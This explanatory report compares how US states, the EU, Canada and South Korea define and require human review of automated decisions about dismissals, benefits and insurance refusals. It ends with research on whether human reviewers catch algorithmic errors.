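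## How American states define human review

No federal statute gives Americans a general equivalent of Article 22, so the states have written their own rules, which differ on how much a human reviewer must do. Dismissal is a useful case for comparing them, because employers in California will soon have to follow two sets of rules on it, and employers in Colorado will have to follow a third.

Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores workers by the items they pick per hour and recommends dismissing anyone who scores below 90. One worker picked 12,000 items in 160 hours, so her score is 75. But her supervisor had told her to spend 40 of those hours training a new colleague, and the software counted them as picking time. Her real rate over the other 120 hours was 100 items an hour. A manager receives the score and the recommendation.

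### California's rule on dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the software, according to the text of the act in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a human corroborate the decision. If the output is only one consideration among several, the act requires no review. The act does not define "solely" or "primarily".

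The reviewer may corroborate the decision with evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, but may instead use only the data that produced the output. An earlier version of the bill called for an independent investigation, which would have been much more likely to help the warehouse worker. A reviewer who opens the scanner records will find 12,000 items and 160 hours and conclude that the score is right, because the records don't show what she was doing in those hours. An investigator who had to look beyond the system's data would probably have asked her supervisor. Rechecking the data can still catch simpler mistakes, such as arithmetic errors.

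The employer may not use the output for the decision if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. But the act sets no standard for the reviewer's training, time or authority, and the reviewer can be the same manager who wants the dismissal.

An employer that relied primarily on the system must say so in writing when it tells the employee of the decision, and must confirm that a human corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a description of her data. If it listed 160 hours of picking, she would see the mistake at once. However, the act does not require an employer that regards the score as secondary to notify her, so she may never learn about the score.

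The act shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone has shown that it used an automated system for the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible, since only the employer knows what its manager looked at. But the clause is badly drafted. It applies once someone proves that the employer used the system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and deactivation usually means removing a driver or courier from an app. An employer could argue that an ordinary dismissal is neither. A court might well reject this argument, because the same sentence also mentions termination.

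The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. The act does not expressly let employees sue, although a separate California statute allows them to seek some Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf. A union contract can waive the whole act if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

SB 947 is narrower than SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would also have required employers to notify workers before using automated decision systems. SB 947 requires notice only after a decision, and only if the employer relied primarily on the system. Newsom objected that SB 7's advance notice requirement was unfocused and would cover even innocuous tools, that the bill's restrictions were too broad, and that the state should first see how its new privacy regulations worked.

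### Colorado's definition

Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services, with exemptions for many insurers and healthcare providers. Unlike SB 947, it defines in some detail the review that people can request after an adverse outcome. In the text from the Colorado General Assembly, the reviewer must:

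1. have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
2. consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
3. have training in conducting the review;
4. not default to the system's output; and
5. have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

The requirement to consider primary evidence would help the warehouse worker most. The staff rota is primary evidence of what she was doing during the 40 hours, and a reviewer who looked only at the score would not have done a meaningful review. To make the last item on the list possible, developers must tell deployers about their systems' known limitations and, where applicable, how to review the output. They don't have to reveal source code or model weights. The definition covers authority, information and competence,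 but it doesn't mention time, so a reviewer with a quota of four minutes per case might qualify.

Deployers must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute does not define that phrase, as the law firm Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes, but it required the state's attorney general to clarify the right to review by 1 January. The rules he adopted in November set out when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

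The act creates no new private right of action, so someone whose request a company wrongly refuses cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform people and review decisions. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action if he thinks the company can fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. People keep their rights under other laws, including anti-discrimination laws.

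### When the manager has seen the score

The right to a review exists only if the technology "materially influenced" the decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. A dismissed worker can rarely prove either, because she would have to know what her manager was thinking.

The attorney general's rules deal with this through a presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the version adopted on 19 November. If a system produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

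- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so; and
- had the authority and the expertise to do so.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts. The statute's definition of a meaningful review does not mention time, but time still matters when the employer tries to show that a human made the original decision.

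In the rules' hiring example, a manager examines candidates' work samples, interviews each of them and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. If she simply hires the top-ranked candidate, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

An employer could avoid the presumption by having managers decide before they see any score. In hiring, this might be good practice anyway, since the manager would have to form her own opinion. It would not work at the warehouse, where the manager is considering dismissing the worker only because the software picked her out. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the version of the rules proposed in August also covered output that screens what the decision-maker sees.

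If the employer cannot rebut the presumption, the worker has the rights that follow an adverse outcome. According to Staney, the employer must explain within 30 days what part the technology played, and must answer any request for more information within 15 days. If the worker asks for a human review, the employer must confirm her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. It must not use AI to assist in the review.

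The presumption does not mean that the employer did anything wrong. It only decides whether the act's duties apply.

### Objections to the Colorado rules

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Suppose a manager carefully investigates 100 workers and decides to dismiss ten, the same ten the software had recommended dismissing. The software did not affect the decisions, but the presumption would apply to all ten dismissals. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that the rule therefore penalises accuracy and gives employers less reason to conduct human reviews.

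The first half of this is right, but the second half is doubtful, because a careful review lets an employer rebut the presumption. The rule does penalise careful managers who keep no records. But someone has to bear the risk of missing evidence, and it is fairer to put it on the employer, which can record what its manager examined, than on a worker who wasn't present for the review.

In the October draft, the presumption applied only if the output was consistent with the outcome. The Chamber asked the state to delete that condition and wanted a narrower test based on the manager's authority and her independent review. The condition does not appear in the adopted wording as Staney quotes it. If the attorney general did drop it, he seems to have broadened the presumption, since an employer that departs from a score now has to offer that fact as rebuttal evidence.

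Businesses had more success with the definition of a trivial factor. The August proposal offered two standards. Under the first, almost any output that was more than trifling would count. Under the second, an output would count only if it was a substantial factor in the decision. Crenshaw (2026) argued for the second standard in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, and the state adopted it in the October draft.

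Crenshaw also attacked the August proposal's conditions for human review. The reviewer could not be a subordinate of the original decision-maker, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. He said that small firms might have nobody who qualified. That is a difficulty for a shop with five employees, but a review by the manager's assistant would not be worth much. He was more persuasive in objecting to a passage that treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, since a good reviewer will uphold a correct decision.

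Crenshaw also objected to the ban on AI assistance, but the state kept it. The ban prevents a company from having a second system write the reviewer's conclusions. But it may also stop the reviewer from using AI to search a year of shift records for the 40 hours of training, which would make the review slower without making it more independent.

Other industry groups worried about the volume of reviews. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, warned that giving routine matters the same right to review as dismissals would leave firms less time for the people who most needed it. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, asked the state to exclude software that only sorts accounts or applications for human review. Sorting can be harmless if a person then examines every file with equal care, but it is less so if a "high risk" label makes the reviewer suspicious of an application.

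The lenders' association AFSA (2026) complained that its members might have two months or less to find and train reviewers once the rules were settled. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that businesses again asked for more time at a hearing on 26 October. The state kept the 1 January date but said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement is not binding and leaves the key terms undefined.

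Consumer groups thought the draft rules were too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called them a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The statute gives some grounds for that worry, because a company can argue that its software had no material influence on the decision and, if that fails, that a review would not be commercially reasonable. The person affected can't sue under the act to challenge either argument.

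### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy agency issued the state's other set of rules on automated decisions, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, sets out what counts as involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently based on that review.

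Colorado's wider definition has a limited effect because an employer there can also escape most of the act's duties by proving that a human made a thorough and independent decision. But the employer must overcome a presumption against it, which the California regulations do not contain. A California business can decide for itself that its managers are sufficiently involved, and must defend that view only if someone challenges it.

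A covered business must tell people in advance how it uses the system and what part humans play. It must also let them either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Exceptions include systems used only to assess whether an applicant can do a job, provided they work and do not discriminate unlawfully. Small firms are mostly exempt, because a business is covered only if its annual revenue exceeds about $28 million, it handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or it earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no such threshold.

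Both sets of rules reward companies for putting a competent person in charge of the original decision. That may well prevent more mistakes than an appeal would, since many people never appeal. But, as under Article 22, someone whose case a manager examined badly can lose her right to an explanation and a second review.

### Denials that only a clinician may make

Health insurance laws are simpler because they reserve a decision for a particular profession. Insurers often refuse to pay for a treatment because they judge it medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care wholly or partly on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that a treatment is unnecessary. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation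 and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

The act allows insurers to use AI to assist with reviews as long as it relies on the patient's own clinical information, and not only on data about groups, and does not replace a provider's judgement. It restricts who may decide only when a patient might go without care, so an insurer can still approve routine requests by computer. This division is sensible because a patient who is mistakenly refused may go untreated, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer money.

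Several states passed similar laws in 2025:

| State | Rule on refusals of care |
|---|---|
| Arizona | A medical director must review the refusal individually and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Maryland | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska | An AI system may not be the sole basis for a refusal on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas | An automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" |

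Nebraska's rule allows a doctor to follow software's recommendation to refuse if she has at least one other reason for the refusal. The Texas wording is stricter. An insurer whose software recommends refusals would have to show that the doctor, not the software, made each one. Virginia has a rule like Nebraska's for criminal justice. An AI tool's recommendation may not be the only basis for decisions such as sentencing.

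A reviewer with a medical licence is competent to judge a claim and can be disciplined by a licensing board for signing refusals carelessly, but may still rush. Reports that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in seconds helped to prompt these laws, yet SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review. It does list what the clinician must consider, including the patient's history, so a regulator can check whether a review was long enough to cover it.

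### Lawsuits and federal law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 Colorado law that SB 26-189 has since replaced, as Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports. On 27 April the attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, and the legislature passed the replacement soon afterwards. The suspension continues. Staney says that it will last until two weeks after the judge rules. The new act's duties still begin on 1 January, but since nobody except the attorney general can enforce the right to a review, companies that ignore it will face no penalty under the act while the suspension lasts.

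The federal government has also opposed state laws on AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and in the order he criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. An executive order cannot itself override a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. On 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado act and the California privacy regulations to take effect on schedule.

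Patients generally cannot rely on state insurance laws like SB 1120 if their coverage comes from an employer that pays medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process the claims, as many large employers do. ERISA, a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, largely prevents states from regulating such plans.

### One dismissal in two states

Suppose the warehouse is large enough for the privacy regulations to apply, and the manager dismisses the worker after July 2027, when all three sets of rules should be in effect. The result depends on what she does before the dismissal.

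| What the manager does | SB 947 | California privacy regulations | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the recommendation without looking further | Forbids the dismissal, because the employer relied solely on the system | Apply, so the worker can opt out beforehand or appeal | Presumes influence, so the worker can ask for a review |
| Checks only the scanner records | Probably allows it, because the records corroborate the score | Probably apply, because she ignored other relevant information | Probably still presumes influence |
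| Reads the records and the rota, and questions the supervisor | Forbids using the score, once she finds it misleading | Do not apply | Lets the employer rebut the presumption |

The manager who checks only the scanner records is the most troubling case. She has done what SB 947 seems to require, and the worker still loses her job over 40 hours she spent following instructions. In California, the worker would do better to rely on the privacy regulations, which SB 947 leaves in force, because an appeal would let her explain what she had been doing. If the employer offers an opt-out instead of an appeal, the worker would have needed to use it before the decision, when she had no reason to think her score was wrong.

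In Colorado she could ask for a human review and show the reviewer the rota. The act does not require an employer to correct a score, but she could have her picking hours corrected because they are a fact. Changing them from 160 to 120 would raise her rate to 100 an hour. The review could take 45 days, and she might be without wages during that time. The August proposal would have made employers suspend a decision during the review where possible, but Crenshaw opposed this requirement as disruptive.

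If the Colorado employer refuses the review without a good reason, the worker can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the act. In California, the Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief while investigating a breach of SB 947, which might let her keep her job in the meantime. The $500 penalty is unlikely to deter a large warehouse operator, since it may well be less than a week of her wages.

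## Duties to design and staff human oversight

A human reviewer in Colorado may correct the warehouse worker's score, but the software will keep counting other workers' training time as picking time. Preventing that requires rules for both the system and the organisation that runs it. The European Union, Canada, the US government and South Korea all require developers or deployers to arrange human oversight before anyone complains.

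Suppose a public agency receives 90,000 applications a year for housing benefit. An AI system reads each applicant's form and bank statements and recommends whether to grant the benefit. One of 15 officers then decides. One applicant's brother sent her €3,000 for their mother's funeral. The system counts the money as income and recommends refusing her application.

### What the EU requires of developers

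The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The Act's consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer may build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. In the housing system, the developer might build a screen that shows which payments led to a refusal, and specify that officers open the bank statements before they refuse anyone.

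The developer must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
5. intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button.

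An officer who knows that the system can't tell gifts from income has a reason to look at the €3,000. If the screen shows that this payment caused the recommendation, she can find it in seconds and grant the benefit. If she finds ten similar payments in a week, the agency may need to stop the system, because her colleagues have probably refused people for the same reason.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it only requires the developer to help officers stay aware of the bias. A warning on the screen might be enough. No one has to show that officers resist the bias, and a person who knows about a bias may still have it.

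Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which usually means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the rule exists because a false match can have serious consequences. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a close resemblance that fools one person may well fool the other.

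The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those areas, a false match could lead to someone's arrest or detention. The rule wouldn't help most benefit claimants either, because it covers only remote identification, which under the Act doesn't include checking that a person is who she says she is.

### What the EU requires of deployers

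Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The article specifies no number of overseers and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. If the housing agency's 15 officers each work 200 seven-hour days a year, they have 14 minutes for each application. If the agency cuts the team to three, they have less than three minutes. An applicant could argue that officers with so little time lack the necessary support, but the Act contains no figure for deciding this.

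Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a deployer's decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect the person, and she must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the explanation that goes with Article 22 of the GDPR, this one is available even if an officer took a real part in the decision. The housing applicant could therefore learn that the agency had treated her brother's money as income. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision, so she would still have to use the ordinary appeal process.

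A deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies. A country could therefore fine a bank for assigning untrained overseers but exempt its own housing agency from fines for the same breach.

### The delay to December 2027

Deployers don't have to comply with most of these duties yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, a few days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August. The new start date for stand-alone systems like the housing agency's is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for AI that is part of a product, such as a medical device, is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

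The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. The amendment postponed duties in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86, which contains this right, is in a later chapter. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). The housing applicant could therefore argue that she already has the right. The agency could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so no system counts as high-risk yet.

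The delay gives regulators and standards bodies time to explain what effective oversight involves. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have worked on a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission approves such a standard, developers who follow it can presume they comply with the requirements it covers. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline that covers Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. The Commission's draft guidelines, which the law firm Paul, Weiss describes, cover the preliminary question of which systems are high-risk.

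### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal government policy rather than a statute, has been binding on federal departments since 2019. It makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for each system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so an agency can't avoid it by having an officer sign every decision.

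How much a human must do depends on the system's impact level. In the directive's 2023 text, and in the changes proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the levels work as follows:

| Level | Likely effect of the decision | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | Need not take part directly |
| II | Moderate, and probably reversible | Need not take part directly |
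| III | High, and hard to reverse | Make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, and irreversible | Make the final decision |

A department sets the level by completing a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for those measures may deduct 15% from its risk score. Level III begins at 51% of the maximum risk score.

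Suppose the housing system scores 92 points for risk, or 54%. That puts it in Level III, so an officer must decide every application. If the department also earns 62 points for its consultations, privacy safeguards and data checks, it can reduce the risk score to about 78 points, or 46%. That puts the system in Level II, where it may refuse applicants without an officer's decision. Good safeguards make a system less dangerous, but a refused applicant still loses the same amount of money, and a privacy safeguard won't reveal that a payment was for a funeral.

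The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they can't answer. This is sensible for safeguards, since a department gets no credit for one it can't confirm. But for risks, a department that doesn't know whether its system has a problem gets a lower risk score than one that has found a problem. Departments must publish their final assessments, so outsiders can at least challenge the answers.

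The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as strengthening testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The 2024 proposal would have required departments to document each time a human overrode the system and to use those records to find faults. This would be useful because each override corrects only one case, while a record of 200 overrides for funeral payments would show that the system needs fixing. For refusals above Level I, the proposal would also have required departments to tell people how officers had used the system's output.

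### The US budget office's memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, sets the US government's rules for its own agencies' use of AI. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. They presume that AI used to decide eligibility for important federal benefits or to detect benefit fraud is high-impact. Having a human decision-maker does not exempt a system, but an agency can still argue that its officers base their decisions mainly on something other than the AI's output. It must document that conclusion and publish a summary.

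An agency must follow seven practices for high-impact AI:

- test the system before using it;
- assess its likely impact;
- monitor its performance;
- train and assess its operators;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate; and
- invite comments from users and the public.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. This should prevent confusion like that over Australia's job-seeker system, because an official who has signed can't easily say later that the system was someone else's responsibility. But the official accepts the risk of the whole system and may never see an individual application.

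An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't follow the practices. Its chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate that decision and must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days. Small pilot projects are exempt. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a refused applicant can't sue an agency for breaching it. It covers only federal agencies, although states run several of the country's largest benefit programmes, including unemployment insurance.

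Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and the results were mixed. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the new compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses of AI and withdrew four others from operation. The Department of Energy instead reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Reclassifying a general office assistant may well be correct, but the department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. Several departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had published no update.

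A later memorandum, M-26-04, covers the language models that agencies buy. According to Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, contracts must now require these models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but neither requirement would help an officer notice a detail such as a funeral payment.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act, too, has a category of "high-impact" AI. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the category includes systems that public institutions use to check whether people qualify for public services.

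Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to manage its risks, protect users, explain its results, ensure human supervision and keep documents (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). The law firm Cooley (2026) says the supervision duty requires a mechanism for people to intervene. Cooley adds that operators need only "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights beforehand, whereas Canadian departments must complete their assessment.

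These duties fall on businesses and bodies that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it. The company that sold the housing system is clearly covered. The housing agency may be covered too, because it uses the system to provide a public service, but it could argue that it is only the company's customer. If the agency is right, the company must still make human intervention possible, but Article 34 does not require the agency to assign anyone competent to intervene.

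The penalties are small. If an operator fails to supervise its system, the science ministry must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it disobeys. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* reports that a draft of the decree also mentioned a possible grace period. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reports that civil society groups called the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent", while businesses said it would make Korean AI less competitive.

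### One housing system under four sets of rules

| | Who oversees | Power to intervene | Records | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Competent, trained people whom the deployer assigns | They can override any output or stop the system | Logs, for at least six months | Large fines, though perhaps not for public bodies |
| Canada | A senior official for the system, and an officer for each decision at Levels III and IV | The officer makes the final decision | A published assessment and documented decisions | Treasury Board measures against the institution or individuals |
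| United States | Trained operators, and an official who signs for the risk | A fail-safe where practicable | An impact assessment and public summaries of waivers | The agency must stop using the system |
| South Korea | People whom the operator chooses | A mechanism for intervention | Documents on safety measures | A corrective order, then a small fine |

The woman with the funeral payment would probably be best protected in Canada if the system were at Level III, because an officer would have to decide her application whether or not she complained. At Level II she might have only an appeal. In the EU she will eventually have trained officers and an explanation, and in the United States she should have a human review if the benefit is a federal one. South Korea's Act would help her mainly if the agency counts as an operator. None of the four jurisdictions sets a minimum time for examining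 an application, so a strict quota could still make any of these protections ineffective.

### Whether the duties are too vague to enforce

McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece for The Next Web, complains that governments demand a human overseer, but nobody "says who exactly the person is", how to do the job or how to enforce it. She adds that overseers may hand the work back to a machine. Her example is a group of contractors who graded answers for OpenAI and reportedly lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

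McClune is partly wrong about the EU, where Article 26 requires the deployer to choose who oversees the system, so a company that can't say who that is is in breach. Her complaint about how overseers are to do the job is stronger. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover requirements such as awareness of automation bias. An inspector can't check an officer's awareness as directly as she can press a stop button to see whether the system stops.

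Regulators reply that the duties have to be flexible because systems differ, and that guidance can make them specific enough. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, argues in a checklist on human intervention that high-risk uses need more formal and robust oversight than low-risk ones, but that every organisation should define and document its arrangements. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist's practical requirements include assigned roles, training with realistic scenarios, decision logs and reviews after failures. DLA Piper adds that an overseer needs independence and time, neither of which Article 26 mentions.

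Other regulators have made similar demands. Under the Dutch authority's 2025 guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, assessors must consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Those factors would include an applicant's explanation of her brother's payment. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of privacy regulators, passed a resolution calling for overseers capable of monitoring the systems they oversee. South Korea has set out the most detail. According to Baker Botts, ministry notices under the Act and decree specify what operators must document, and non-binding guidelines supply checklists and forms.

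This reply works well for the worst cases. If the logs show that an officer confirmed 400 refusals in an hour, she spent an average of nine seconds on each, and a regulator can conclude that there was no effective oversight without defining the term precisely. The reply works less well for an officer who has completed her training, spends the full 14 minutes on the file and still misses the funeral payment. Her agency could satisfy every item on a checklist even if its officers corrected very few errors.

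A regulator could measure this directly by adding 50 test files with wrong recommendations to the officers' queue. If the officers corrected 40, their success rate would be 80%. The four sets of rules don't specify whether that is high enough, but the agency could compare it with the success rate of officers who decide similar files without seeing the recommendations. If those officers decided 45 of 50 correctly, the system would be causing its overseers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

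## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Research suggests that the housing officers would do badly on such a test. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills, calling for human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Another 14 emphasize that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight.

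Green's main argument is that judging a prediction is harder than making one, so people reject good advice and accept bad advice. An agency usually adopts a prediction system because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Police in London who tried out live facial recognition thought the computer's matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges sometimes depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, people did not defer to an algorithm against contrary evidence. However, they were more willing to accept a low prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human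 expert.

Green adds that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe and, like the operators Elish describes, takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify in writing why the decision should involve one at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Developers would test this oversight first with laypeople and then with the officials who would carry it out. The agency would publish the results and need approval from the public or an elected body, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the city council's approval for surveillance technology. After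 that, it would keep tracking how officials override the algorithm.

This demand is reasonable for a system that will affect tens of thousands of people, since a trial with a few dozen officers costs little by comparison. But Green's pessimism about the results may not apply to drafts and summaries, which are easier to check than the predictions he mainly wrote about.

### When the answer is in the file

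Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. A creditor can request one when the debtor hasn't responded to the lawsuit. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and must check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a serious defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less. The court had reviewed these cases by hand, so human reviewers can miss errors even when no machine has misled them.

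The researchers then built an assistant on a language model, GPT-4.1. It marks each requirement as satisfied or not and cites the passages in the file that support its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly assigned some of the students to use the assistant. Those students judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and spent 26% less time on each requirement. When a creditor's request went beyond its original complaint, students with the assistant noticed in 17 of 18 reviews and students without it in 11. Students with the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided students got the answer right, but they caught most of its mistakes.

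The files averaged 55 pages. Finding the date of a debtor's last payment in one takes a while, but if the assistant gives a date and its page number, a student can confirm it in seconds. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that involved this kind of search. Tracing who had owned a debt took more reasoning, and the students missed three of six defects in that task with or without the assistant.

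The trial compared the assistant with no assistant, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citations. The students also had a checklist and more than twice as much time per case as the court's staff. With only four minutes per case, they might have opened fewer of the cited pages.

### When the answer is a judgement

Doctors have done worse when researchers planted errors in AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others despite their training.

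Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect more precisely in a study of mammograms, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
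|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had all the evidence in front of them, but a mammogram doesn't confirm a rating the way a bank statement confirms a date of payment, so a radiologist who is unsure has little basis for rejecting the suggestion. Experience helped, though even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The study's design put them at a disadvantage. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, and no one would knowingly use a product with that error rate. The radiologists also didn't learn the outcomes, which would presumably have lowered their trust.

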